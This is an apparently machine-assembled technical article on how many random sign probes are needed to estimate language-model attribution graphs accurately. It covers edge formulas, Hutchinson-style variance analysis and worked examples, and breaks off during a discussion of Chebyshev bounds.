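# How many random probes an attribution graph needs before its circuit can be trusted

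## What is an attribution graph, and why estimate it with random probes?

An attribution graph describes how a language model arrived at its next word on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt (words or pieces of words), the internal features that became active as the model processed them, and the logits, the model's scores for candidate next tokens. Each directed edge runs from a source node to a later target node, and its weight is how much the source raised or lowered the target. Researchers then cut the graph down to a circuit, the small part that accounts for most of the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and others have since applied it to open models.

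Computing every edge exactly takes one backward pass (a run of backpropagation) per target, which can mean tens of thousands of passes on a long prompt. Random probes can reduce that number. Each probe gives many targets a random plus or minus sign and adds them into a single backward pass, which produces a signed mixture of all their incoming edges. Multiplying the mixture by one target's sign recovers that target's edges, plus the other targets' edges with random signs. These extra terms add noise to the estimate, which averages to zero over many probes. The practical question is how many probes it takes for the circuit drawn from the estimates to match the one drawn from the exact values.

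### Features and the frozen model

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector for every token position, called the residual stream. As *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes it, every attention head and every MLP sublayer takes its input from this stream and adds its output back to it. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while an MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at a single position. Because outputs are only added, what layer 3 contributed is still available to layer 20, so we can ask about the direct effect of one on the other.

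The individual neurons of an MLP make poor nodes for a graph, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. So researchers train a transcoder as a substitute for the MLP. It takes the same input and predicts the same output, using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source library for building attribution graphs, puts the usual number of features at 32 times the width of the input or more. Each feature has an encoder vector, the direction in the stream that switches it on, and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the stream when active. Its activation is a number that measures how strongly it is on. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or plural nouns.

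Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature adds output at its own layer and all later ones, so that one concept does not need a separate copy in every layer. Their largest, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features.

Transcoders are imperfect substitutes for MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of the test cases. To correct this for a given prompt, they add an error node at each layer and position that holds whatever the transcoder missed. The outputs then match exactly, but only for that prompt.

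The remaining problem is nonlinearity. If raising a feature's activation also changes the attention patterns, no single number describes its effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore fix the attention patterns at their values on the prompt, along with the normalization denominators, the numbers by which each layer rescales its input. They also stop gradients at the MLP outputs, so that an effect passing through a third feature does not count towards the direct edge between two others. This frozen model contains only additions and fixed matrices, so doubling a source's activation exactly doubles its contribution to the target's input.

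Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what the attention heads carried from place to place but not why they attended there. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a second library for this kind of work, lists frozen attention among the limitations of its method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, now offers a type for the model Qwen3-1.7B that adds attention nodes and traces why each one attends where it does. In the standard graph, "exact" means exact for the frozen model. A sketch, the compressed record that a limited number of probes yields, can at best recover that exact graph.

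### The edge formula and the exact algorithm

For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge weight is

A(s,t) = a(s) · d(s)′ J e(t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source, d(s) its decoder vector, e(t) the encoder vector of the target, and the prime marks a transpose. J is the Jacobian of the frozen model, the matrix of derivatives that links a small change in the stream at the source's place to the resulting change at the target's place. It is written here in the backward direction, so that J e(t) is the gradient of the target's input with respect to the stream at the source. With a cross-layer transcoder the source has a decoder vector for every layer it adds to, and one sums the formula over the layers that lie between source and target. Tokens and error nodes have no activation or decoder; their own vector takes the place of a(s)·d(s).

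Ameisen and colleagues expand J into a sum over all paths from source to target. Each step of a path either stays in the residual stream or goes through an attention head, where it is multiplied by that head's fixed attention weight. A single edge can therefore combine a great many paths.

A target's incoming edges add up to its input before the activation function, apart from fixed bias terms in transcoders that have them. The edges therefore decompose the input. If a feature's input is 5, they show how much each source added or subtracted. (The equation in *Circuit Tracing* sums the weights without the source activations, which looks like a mistake, since the surrounding sentence is about edges.)

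The clearest recipe for computing the edges is in an appendix by Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*:

1. Run the model forward on the prompt and record the feature activations, attention patterns and normalization denominators.
2. Choose a target and inject its encoder vector as a gradient at the place where the target takes its input. For a logit, inject the output vector of that token minus the average output vector.
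3. Run one backward pass. It leaves a gradient vector at every earlier layer and position.
4. For every source, take the inner product of its decoder vector with the gradient at its location and multiply by its activation.
5. Go on to the next target.

Suppose a stream is only two numbers wide, and the backward pass from some target leaves the gradient (0.5, 0.2) at a place where three features are active. The first has activation 3 and decoder (1, 0), so its edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The second has activation 2 and decoder (0.5, −1), so its edge is 2 × (0.25 − 0.2) = 0.1. The third has activation 4 and decoder (−0.2, 0.1), so its edge is 4 × (−0.1 + 0.02) = −0.32. If these are the only sources, the target's input is the sum of the edges, 1.28. The second feature is fairly active and has the longest decoder vector, but it contributes only 0.1 because its two parts nearly cancel. Noise can easily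 distort edges like this one.

The backward pass takes the most compute, and it runs once per target however many sources there are. Hanna and Ameisen state that the direct effects are exact, given the frozen quantities. The target can be a word, a feature or a concept direction such as toxicity, which Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* Their "linear probes" are small classifiers trained on a model's activations and are unrelated to random probes.

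### What the exact graph costs

Ameisen and colleagues report that each token position has on the order of a hundred active features, and that even short prompts produce millions of edges. These figures are consistent, since thirty tokens with a hundred features each give 3,000 features and about 4.5 million pairs. If the features are spread evenly over layers and positions, roughly half of those pairs have a source in an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier position, so a little over two million edges are possible. This is an estimate rather than a count from a real graph, and prompts vary. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives 600 to 5,000 raw features as typical, which its selection step reduces to between 200 and 700.

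The exact method is reasonably fast on graphs of this size. Hanna and Ameisen used the circuit-tracer library on the open Qwen-3 models, capping each graph at the 7,500 most influential feature nodes and adding at most ten logits. Attribution took from a few seconds on the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter model. The library also runs many backward passes in parallel. The defaults listed for PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, a packaged version of the library, are 7,500 feature nodes and batches of 256, so a full graph takes about 30 batches. For one short prompt on a small model, replacing the exact method with random probes would save only about a minute.

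The reason to use probes is to handle longer prompts, larger models and studies that need thousands of graphs. Hanna and colleagues point out that the number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, which slows attribution and eventually makes the table of edges prohibitively large. At a hundred features per token, a 1,000-token prompt would have 100,000 features. The exact method would need 100,000 backward vectors, or about 390 batches, and the full table would take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A cap of 7,500 would leave more than 90% of the features without incoming edges. These numbers are extrapolated from the figure of a hundred features per token. Probes reduce the number of passes, but they save storage only if one keeps the sketch and computes edges from it when needed, instead of storing the whole table of estimates.

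Random probes should be compared with an existing way to save computation. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph outward from the output. They compute the incoming edges of the logits, use these to estimate each feature's influence on the output, run backward passes from the most influential features, and update the estimates, repeating until they have explored a set number of nodes. Hanna and Ameisen choose their 7,500 nodes in the same way, recomputing influence at intervals. Every edge found this way is exact, but the method can miss features that matter. If a feature acts on the output only through an unexplored node, its edge into that node hasn't been computed, so its influence is underestimated and it may never be explored.

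Random probing instead gives every target an estimate, but no estimate is exact. Whether it works better than expansion by influence depends on how concentrated the influence is. If a few hundred nodes carry nearly all of it, expansion will find them and probes will add little.

### Coarser graphs

Much circuit research uses larger nodes, such as the whole attention heads and MLP sublayers in the graphs that CircuitKIT handles. Even these graphs have many edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) counts 32,491 possible edges in gpt2-small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. Attribution patching, a gradient-based method, can score all of them approximately from one forward and one backward pass. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) also uses the term "attribution graphs", but its nodes are token positions at each layer rather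 than features.

When a node is a whole head or a whole layer, its output is a vector, and the effect of one node on another is a block of the Jacobian with perhaps a million entries rather than a single number. Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, keeps these matrices as edges. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, reduce each block to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and use it to measure how strongly an input token affects the logits at a later position. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), computing one full Jacobian, from one input position to the final hidden state, takes as many backward passes as the model's width, which is in the thousands for a modern model.

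Random probes are well suited to estimating the sum of squared entries of a block J. This sum equals the trace of J′J, which is the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. The Hutchinson estimator averages z′Mz over random vectors z, and the expected value is the trace of M. But a good estimate of a block's size is weak evidence that feature edges are estimated well. The size pools a very large number of entries and cannot be negative, so the estimate can't get its sign wrong. A feature edge is one signed number, which may be the small remainder of large terms that cancel.

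### Four ways for a conclusion to change

An estimated graph will differ from the exact one in nearly every digit, but most of these differences don't matter because they wouldn't change what a reader concludes from the graph. Estimation error can change a reader's conclusions in four ways.

The order of edges can change. When a user selects a node in circuit-tracer's viewing tool, it shows the nodes that contribute most to that node, and people read from the top. Little is lost if the fifth and sixth contributors trade places, but if the first drops to tenth, the reader labels the node by the wrong causes.

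A node or edge that survives pruning in the exact graph can be missing from the estimated circuit, or the reverse. Pruning keeps only the most influential nodes and edges. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, it reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold, so many edges fall close to the cutoff. Comparing nodes alone is also not enough because, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) observes, lists of nodes cannot distinguish two circuits that have the same components but connect them differently.

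An estimated edge can have the wrong sign, so that an edge that suppresses its target appears to promote it. This would be a real error of interpretation for the −0.32 edge in the toy example but harmless for an edge of 0.001, so a count of flipped signs means little unless it is weighted by edge size.

Finally, the account of the mechanism, which is usually what a paper reports, can change. Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph had features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. To check this, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and switched on features for California at ten times their usual strength. The top answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. Six separate features make up the Texas node in their annotated graph. Losing one or two of them to noise would not change the account,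 but losing the edges from Dallas into all six would make a two-step inference look like a direct association between a city and a capital.

Some explanations depend on fewer edges than that. Hanna and Ameisen argue that Qwen-3 (14B) writes "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" because its features for "accountant" are already active. As part of their evidence, they changed the activations of these features while holding all other features fixed. This affected the article much less than when the other features could respond, so much of the argument depends on the edges from "accountant" into features for saying "a" or "an". A sketch could miss this mechanism if it estimated those edges poorly, even if it preserved most of the graph.

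Even without probes, how far two circuits agree depends heavily on how they are compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from transformers they had trained to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights held at zero. The overlap was low for groups of connections, at times close to chance. It was much higher for sets of attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but fell sharply when ties were broken at random. Probe noise also breaks ties at random, since two nodes with equal exact scores will almost never have equal estimates. A comparison that ignores this will count differences in how tied nodes are ranked as errors in the estimated graph.

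### No direct test so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have built the same attribution graph both exactly and from random probes and then compared the resulting circuits. The closest studies each leave out a different part of this comparison.

The closest measurements on a real model come from Maiorca and colleagues. They applied Hutchinson's estimator to a random subset of Jacobian blocks in Qwen2.5-0.5B, over 85 documents, and compared the result with an attention-based statistic that takes much less compute. The average rank correlation was 0.635. Both probe noise and the real difference between the two quantities affect this correlation, so the size of the noise cannot be determined from it. They found that the estimator required too much compute for comparisons across models, so they used the gradient of a single log-probability instead.

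Only Krasnovsky recommends probe counts for something called a circuit: 4 to 8 for the Jacobian of each node and 8 to 12 for the whole circuit. These counts are for estimating a summary score of how coherently the circuit behaves, not its edges. They are also untested, because the paper leaves experiments on language models for later, and its one simulation, on a toy circuit of six nodes, computes singular values exactly and uses no probes for the score.

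*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) estimates the whole map from one layer's stream to the last layer's with only eight random vectors per prompt. It averages over 100 prompts and all their token positions, which removes noise that would remain in an attribution graph, since the graph concerns a single prompt.

A feature edge is a single entry of a matrix, and the closest result on estimating such entries comes from outside language models. *Random Probing for Structural Self-Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) estimates individual entries from random sign vectors and proves that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of probes, so halving the typical error takes four times as many probes.

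## How does a random probe estimate an edge, and how noisy is one probe?

Every estimate that uses random probes rests on one identity. Let z be a Rademacher probe, a vector whose entries are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance. The product zz′ is a square table with z_i·z_j in row i and column j. Each diagonal entry is a sign times itself, which is always 1. Each off-diagonal entry is the product of two independent signs, so it averages to zero. The expected value of the table is therefore the identity matrix:

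E[zz′] = I

Multiplying by the identity matrix I changes nothing, so we can insert I anywhere in a product of matrices and vectors, replace it with zz′, and still get the right answer on average. The replacement splits the product into two parts. Probes save passes because we can compute each part once and reuse it in many products. The estimate from a single probe is noisy because the off-diagonal entries of zz′ are +1 or −1 rather than zero.

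### From traces to single entries

Hutchinson (1989), in *A Stochastic Estimator of the Trace of the Influence Matrix*, used the identity to help choose how strongly to smooth a curve through noisy data. The usual criterion for this choice requires the trace of the influence matrix, which turns the observed values into the fitted ones. On a large data set it takes too long to compute every entry of this matrix M, but multiplying it by a vector is quick. Hutchinson drew a probe z, computed Mz, and took the inner product with z:

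z′Mz = Σ_i M_ii + Σ_{i≠j} M_ij·z_i·z_j

The first sum is the trace, and the second averages to zero. Girard's earlier estimator used normally distributed entries, but random signs are easier to generate and give a lower variance.

*An estimator for the diagonal of a matrix* (Bekas, Kokiopoulou and Saad, 2007) estimates each diagonal entry M_ii by the product of z_i and entry i of Mz. Summing these estimates over i gives Hutchinson's estimate, as *Stochastic diagonal estimation* (Baston and Nakatsukasa, 2022) shows. Physicists first used the method to calculate the electronic structure of materials. Machine learning researchers later used it to estimate the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives, which helps to scale each training step.

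To estimate an edge, we multiply entry i of Mz by z_j instead of z_i, which makes the expected value M_ij. This is the same as swapping columns i and j of M and then estimating diagonal entry i. The signs all have the same distribution, so the swap doesn't affect the noise, and every result about the noise in a single diagonal entry also holds for an off-diagonal entry.

In *AZ-NAS*, Lee and Ham (2024) recovered all the entries of a Jacobian this way to rank network designs before training them. They sent random signs backward through one block of a network and averaged the products of the resulting gradients with the signs. They had to treat the block as linear, which is an approximation. The frozen model behind an attribution graph is already linear, so the same step is exact on average there.

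### Probing one place in the residual stream

The most direct use of the identity is to put the probe into the residual stream at the place where a target takes its input. Let c be the source's contribution as it arrives there, which is the vector a(s)·J′d(s), and let e be the target's encoder vector e(t). The edge is the inner product c·e, and inserting zz′ between the two vectors gives

A(s,t) ≈ (c·z)(e·z)

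The factor e·z can be computed without a pass through the model. To compute c·z, we inject z as a gradient at the target's layer and position and run one backward pass, which gives Jz at the source. The inner product of Jz with a(s)·d(s) is c·z. The same pass can therefore be used for every source and for every target at that layer and position.

To find the variance, multiply out the two factors. Each pair of coordinates i and j contributes (c_i·e_j + c_j·e_i)·z_i·z_j. A product of two different signs has variance 1, and the products for different pairs are uncorrelated, so the variance is the sum of the squared coefficients. This simplifies to

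‖c‖²‖e‖² + (c·e)² − 2 Σ_i c_i²e_i²

where ‖c‖ is the length of c. The same result follows from Hutchinson's variance formula, which Avron and Toledo (2011) quote in *Randomized Algorithms for Estimating the Trace of an Implicit Symmetric Positive Semi-Definite*: twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. Here the matrix is ce′, and one must first replace it with its symmetric version, (ce′ + ec′)/2. Avron and Toledo state the formula for any square matrix, but it holds only for symmetric ones. Take a 2×2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top right corner. The estimate is z₁z₂, which has variance 1, but the formula gives 2.

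The error from one probe can be much larger than the edge itself. Suppose a source contributes (1, −2) and its target's encoder vector is (0.5, 0.2), so the edge is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. With z = (1, 1) the estimate is −1 × 0.7 = −0.7, and with z = (1, −1) it is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The other two probes have these signs reversed and give the same two estimates. The average equals the edge, 0.1, but each estimate is off by 0.8, eight times the edge.

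In a wide stream, the standard deviation of one probe is close to ‖c‖‖e‖, the product of the two vectors' lengths, unless a few coordinates dominate both vectors. The edge is that product times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so at a cosine of 0.1 the standard deviation is about ten times the edge.

Averaging over many probes would reduce this, but at a single site the exact method needs very few passes. A hundred active features per token position, spread evenly over the 18 layers of Ameisen and colleagues' research model, make five or six targets at each layer and position, so five or six exact passes finish the job. Five probes would still leave a standard deviation of about 4.5 times the edge at a cosine of 0.1. (These are calculations from an even spread, not counts from a real graph.)

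Probing a single site could save computation if one wanted the effect on thousands of features there, including inactive ones. The savings are limited, though, because one exact pass per dimension of the residual stream gives the whole Jacobian for that site.

### Random signs on the targets

A better plan is to attach the random signs to the targets themselves and send all of them back together:

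1. Draw a random sign z_t for every target t in the graph.
2. Inject z_t·e(t) as a gradient at each target's place, for all targets at once.
3. Run one backward pass and compute a number at each source as in the exact method. Call it y(s).
4. To estimate the edge from s to t, multiply y(s) by z_t.

The frozen model is linear, and gradients stop at the MLP outputs, so the vectors injected at different layers add up without passing through one another's features. The number at each source is a signed sum of its outgoing edges, y(s) = Σ_t z_t·A(s,t), and step 4 turns it into

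z_t·y(s) = A(s,t) + Σ_{t′≠t} z_t·z_t′·A(s,t′)

The sum on the right is the noise. Its random signs are uncorrelated, so the variance is

Σ_{t′≠t} A(s,t′)² = R(s)² − A(s,t)²

where R(s) is the outgoing norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights of all edges leaving the source. Averaging over p independent probes divides the variance by p. Baston and Nakatsukasa derive the same formula for the diagonal: the variance of one entry is the sum of the squares of the other entries in its row.

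The noise in an edge thus depends on everything else its source does. How strongly other sources act on the target makes no difference.

### Four targets and two probes

Consider a source with edges of 6, −3, 2 and 0 to four targets. Its squared outgoing norm is 36 + 9 + 4 + 0 = 49, so R(s) is 7. The first probe has the signs (+, +, −, +), and the backward pass leaves y = 6 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. The second has (+, −, −, −) and leaves y = 6 + 3 − 2 − 0 = 7. Multiplying each y by the targets' signs gives these estimates:

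| Target | Exact edge | First probe | Second probe | Average | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −7 | −4 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 4.9 |

A single probe gives estimates of the same size for all four targets, differing only in sign, so it can't show which edge is largest. Averaging over several probes begins to separate them. After two probes, the estimate for the edge of 6 is too small, and the estimate for the edge of 2 has the wrong sign. The second target's estimate happens to be exactly right. The fourth target has no edge from this source, but its estimate is −3.

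Such phantom edges are a normal result of the method. *A Tight Analysis of Hutchinson's Diagonal Estimator* (Dharangutte and Musco, 2022) shows that its error bound is tight using a 2×2 matrix that is all zeros except for a 1 in the top right corner. This matrix can be read as a graph in which a source has an edge of size 1 to the second target and no edge to the first. One probe estimates the real edge exactly, because the source has no other edges to add error. But it also gives an estimate of +1 or −1 for the edge to the first target, and the result of that one probe isn't enough to tell which edge is real.

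The two probes in the table happen to be orthogonal (their inner product is zero). Adding two more sign vectors orthogonal to both, (+, +, +, −) and (+, −, +, +), would make the average exact for all four targets. Better probe designs exploit this property, but the exact method also needs only four passes for four targets.

### What the variance means for a real graph

Suppose a source has 1,000 outgoing edges of equal size. The standard deviation of one probe's estimate is then about 32 times the size of an edge, and it takes about 1,000 probes to reduce the noise to the size of an edge. The exact method would need 1,000 passes for the same targets and have no error. If one edge accounts for half of the squared outgoing norm, one probe's standard deviation for that edge equals the edge's size, and 25 probes reduce it to a fifth of that. Probes therefore save work only for sources whose effect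 falls mainly on a few targets.

The squared edges of a source add up to R(s)², so with p probes, at most p of its edges can exceed the standard deviation of their own estimates. With a hundred probes, at most a hundred edges per source can exceed this noise, however many targets there are.

The total error over the whole table is correspondingly large. Dharangutte and Musco prove that the expected squared error of an estimated diagonal, summed over its entries, is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries divided by the number of probes, p. Over every position in a table with T targets, the expected total squared error is therefore (T − 1)/p times the sum of all squared edges. With 7,500 targets and 100 probes, the multiple is about 75. Some of this error falls on pairs in which the target comes before the source. These edges are zero by construction, so one can discard their estimates.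 Most of the rest consists of small errors on a huge number of edges that are close to zero. These errors may be harmless when looking for the strongest edges, but they would ruin any quantity that adds up many weak ones.

The errors are not independent of each other, which partly helps. Two sources that act on the other targets in similar ways receive similar noise from the same probe. When one compares their edges into target t, the shared part cancels, and the variance of the difference is

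Σ_{t′≠t} (A(s₁,t′) − A(s₂,t′))²

Two near-copies of a feature can therefore be compared accurately even when the estimate for each is very noisy. If two sources are unrelated but have the same outgoing norms, noisy estimates make the comparison noisy too.

Placing the signs on the targets also produces far less noise than using random vectors in the stream. Suppose the stream has 2,000 dimensions and six targets, with encoder vectors of length 1, take their input at one site. Suppose also that the source's contribution there, c, points in a direction unrelated to any of them. With a random stream vector, the noise variance scales with the full squared length of the contribution, ‖c‖². With signs on the targets, it scales only with the squared components of c along the six encoder vectors, which total about 6/2,000 of ‖c‖², so the standard deviation is about 18 times smaller. Real features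 are often aligned with the contributions that drive them, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

### The cost of one probe

A probe's backward pass may take more compute than an exact one. If an implementation starts each exact pass at the target's layer, the pass covers only half the model's depth on average, while a probe's pass has to start at the top. In that case, 100 probes take about as much compute as 200 exact passes, which is still far fewer than 7,500.

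The sketch stores one number per source and probe, and a program can regenerate the signs from a random seed. At four bytes per number, a sketch from 500 probes takes up 200 megabytes for the 1,000-token prompt with 100,000 features, compared with 40 gigabytes for the full table. To look up an edge, the program multiplies the source's 500 stored numbers by the target's signs and averages the products, which requires no further pass.

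Only the injected vector is random here, and the backward pass is exact. To reduce the compute needed for training, Bakong, Massoulié and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Approximate Vector-Jacobian Products for Efficient Backpropagation*, randomize the pass too, replacing its exact matrix products with random approximations that are correct on average. The variance at each layer is then the noise added there plus the noise carried back from later layers, which shrinks on the way if the layers' Jacobians are small enough. A transformer's residual stream passes gradients back unchanged alongside whatever the attention heads add, so there is little reason to expect much shrinkage in an attribution graph. Combining the two methods would reduce the compute for each pass but add a second source of noise to every edge.

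### Signs on the sources instead

The method also works in the other direction. Draw a random sign w_s for each source, add w_s·a(s)·d(s) to the stream at every source's place, and carry these changes forward through the frozen model. This is forward-mode differentiation, which multiplies a vector by the Jacobian from the input side, whereas backpropagation works from the output side. At each target, the inner product with the encoder vector gives a signed sum of its incoming edges. Multiplying by w_s gives an estimate of A(s,t) with variance

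Σ_{s′≠s} A(s′,t)²

so each edge is now blurred by the other causes of its target, rather than by the other effects of its source. Baston and Nakatsukasa point out the equivalent fact for diagonals: applying the estimator to a matrix and to its transpose gives different results, and some entries may come out more accurately from the transpose, but never all.

When the graph has equal numbers of sources and targets, putting the random signs on the sources gives the same total expected squared error over all pairs as putting them on the targets, but the error is distributed differently among the edges. Suppose target t has two incoming edges, one of size 2 from a source with an outgoing norm of 2.1, and one of size 0.5 from a source with an outgoing norm of 20. With signs on the targets, the standard deviations of the two estimates are about 0.6 and 20, so the weaker edge will almost always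 appear to be the stronger. With signs on the sources, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 2.

Whether the signs go on the targets or the sources matters when people read a target's incoming edges from strongest to weakest. Signs on the targets give the most noise to edges from sources that are active everywhere, so those sources can rise to the top of lists where they don't belong. Signs on the sources give all the weak edges into one target about the same noise. However, attribution libraries compute exact edges with backward passes, so they would need a separate forward-mode routine to put signs on the sources.

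### The size of a whole block

In coarser graphs, the quantity of interest is often the squared size of a Jacobian block J (the sum of its squared entries). This sum is the trace of J′J, so Hutchinson's original method applies directly. Send a random sign vector z back through the block and take the squared length of the result:

‖Jz‖² = z′J′Jz

(Papers that write J in the forward direction have J′z instead.)

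*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) uses this estimate to train image generators. It penalizes its critic, a network that scores how realistic each part of an image looks, when small changes to the image change the scores too much. The penalty is proportional to the squared size of the critic's Jacobian. Computing it exactly would take one backward pass per score, while a probe takes one pass for all the scores together, and *ROAD* uses a single probe per image. The noise is tolerable because training averages it over many images. A graph for a single prompt lacks this averaging, so it needs more probes.

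Li and colleagues also give the exact variance. Let g_i be the gradient of output coordinate i, which is column i of J. Without their scaling factor, the variance of one probe is

2 Σ_{i≠j} (g_i·g_j)²

The variance is zero when the gradients are all at right angles to each other, and largest when they all lie along one line and have the same length. Avron and Toledo's example of a hard case, the matrix of all ones, corresponds to gradients that lie along one line and have the same length. With n rows, its trace is n and the variance is 2(n² − n), so the standard deviation is about 1.4 times the trace.

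Li and colleagues prove that, for any nonzero block, the standard deviation of one probe is less than √2 times the block's squared size, so averaging 100 probes brings it below about 14% of the squared size. The bound holds at any width, and the noise is much smaller when the effective rank is high, meaning that many directions contribute about equally. The noise for a single edge has no such bound and can be any multiple of the edge's size.

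With several probes, one must square the length of each probe's gradient and then average the squares. Li and colleagues warn that it is easy to average the gradients first by mistake. The random signs then cancel, and the expected result is too small by a factor equal to the number of probes.

The same calculation also applies to feature graphs. A target-sign probe produces a value y(s) at each source s, and the expected value of y(s)² is R(s)², the squared outgoing norm. This is the block estimate for a block with one row. Averaging y(s)² over the probes therefore estimates the noise in that source's edges, with no extra passes. In the example with four targets, the two values of y were 1 and 7, so the average square is 25 and the estimated outgoing norm is 5, while the true value is 7. Two probes are too few for a reliable error bar, but dozens could give a reasonable one for each source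 in the sketch.

### Signs or Gaussian numbers

Random signs are not the only probes that satisfy E[zz′] = I. Any independent entries with mean zero and variance 1 will do, and *Improving stochastic estimates with inference methods* (2011) uses Gaussian (normally distributed) entries to estimate diagonals. The variances of one probe compare as follows:

| Quantity | Variance with signs | Variance with Gaussian entries |
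|---|---|---|
| Edge, with a probe in the stream at one site | ‖c‖²‖e‖² + (c·e)² − 2 Σ c_i²e_i² | ‖c‖²‖e‖² + (c·e)² |
| Edge, with random entries on the targets | R(s)² − A(s,t)² | R(s)² + A(s,t)² |
| Squared size of a block | 2 Σ_{i≠j} (g_i·g_j)² | 2 Σ_{i≠j} (g_i·g_j)² + 2 Σ_i ‖g_i‖⁴ |

Random signs are never worse than Gaussian entries, for the same reason in all three rows. The square of a random sign is always 1, but the square of a Gaussian entry is 1 only on average, so the part of the estimate that should be fixed also fluctuates. Dharangutte and Musco show that the extra variance depends on the fourth moment, the average of the entry's fourth power. For entries with variance 1, the fourth moment is at least 1, and only random signs reach that minimum. For Gaussian entries it is 3.

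Compared with Gaussian probes, random-sign probes help most with dominant edges, which a circuit is most likely to contain. For an edge that carries 1% of its source's squared outgoing norm, the two variances differ by about 2%. For one that carries 90%, the Gaussian variance is 19 times as large. In the example with four targets, switching from signs to Gaussian probes raises the variance for the edge of 6 from 13 to 85 but leaves the variance for the missing edge at 49.

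The original diagonal estimator divides by the sum of the squared probe entries instead of by the number of probes. This simple change removes the fluctuation that Gaussian probes add to the entry one wants. With signs, the two divisors are identical. For Gaussian entries, a formula that Baston and Nakatsukasa derive while proving their error bounds implies a variance of (R(s)² − A(s,t)²)/(p − 2) for an edge. Signs give the same variance with two fewer probes, so the difference hardly matters at 100 probes, but with one or two probes the Gaussian variance is infinite. This fits their conclusion that the two kinds of probe perform about equally except when there are few probes, where signs are better.

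Variance alone doesn't determine how often large errors occur. Avron and Toledo proved a better guarantee for Gaussian probes than for random signs, even though Gaussian probes have larger variance. They saw little difference in their experiments, and later bounds quoted by Baston and Nakatsukasa are slightly better for signs. Avron and Toledo also mention probes with complex entries of length 1, which have lower variance but require more computation. For an edge, a complex probe halves the leading noise term but amounts to two real passes, so two sign probes give the same reduction for the same computation. Random signs are the default in curvlinops, a software library for estimating curvature matrices, and there is no strong reason to choose anything else for edges.

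### Why the axes matter

Rotating a Gaussian probe doesn't change its distribution, so its noise is the same in every coordinate system. Avron and Toledo use this fact to derive the variance of the Gaussian estimate. The noise of a sign probe, however, depends on the axes. Suppose c and e are both (1, 0), so the edge is 1. With a sign probe, the estimate (c·z)(e·z) equals z₁², which is always 1, so there is no noise. If both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, the edge is still 1, but the estimate is either 0 or 2, with a standard deviation of 1. With a Gaussian probe, the standard deviation is √2 in both cases.

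For probes in the residual stream, the advantage of signs is therefore somewhat accidental. Rotating the frozen model's stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave all the edges unchanged but would change the noise of the sign probes. The advantage is small in any case when the stream has thousands of dimensions and the vectors are spread over most of them.

With signs on the targets, the axes are the nodes of the graph, so the noise depends on how the transcoder divides the model's activity into features. If a larger transcoder splits target 1 of the worked example into two features, each with an edge of 3 instead of 6, the source's squared outgoing norm falls from 49 to 31. The standard deviation of one probe for each half is √22, or about 4.7, which is 1.6 times the edge, up from 0.6 times before the split. The model hasn't changed, but each half now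 needs almost seven times as many probes for the same relative accuracy.

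## How many probes keep the ranking of edges stable?

The variance gives the typical size of an error, but a ranking depends on the unusually large ones. A single weak edge, overestimated by chance, can land near the top of a list of thousands. In a graph with a million edges, an error large enough to have only a 1 in 10,000 chance on each edge will still occur about a hundred times. The number of probes a stable ranking needs therefore depends on how fast the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

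### From variance to probability

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that an unbiased estimate is off by η or more is at most its variance divided by η². When the probes put random signs on the targets, the variance after p probes is at most R²/p, where R is the source's outgoing norm, so the probability of such an error is at most R²/(pη²).

If we allow an error of R/10 and a 5% chance of failure, we need 2,000 probes for one edge by Chebyshev's inequality. To get all of a million edges within R/10 at once, we would have to limit each edge's chance of failure to a millionth of 5%, which takes two billion probes by the same inequality. The inequality is this weak because it covers every distribution with the given variance, including those that produce rare but enormous errors, which sums of random signs don't.

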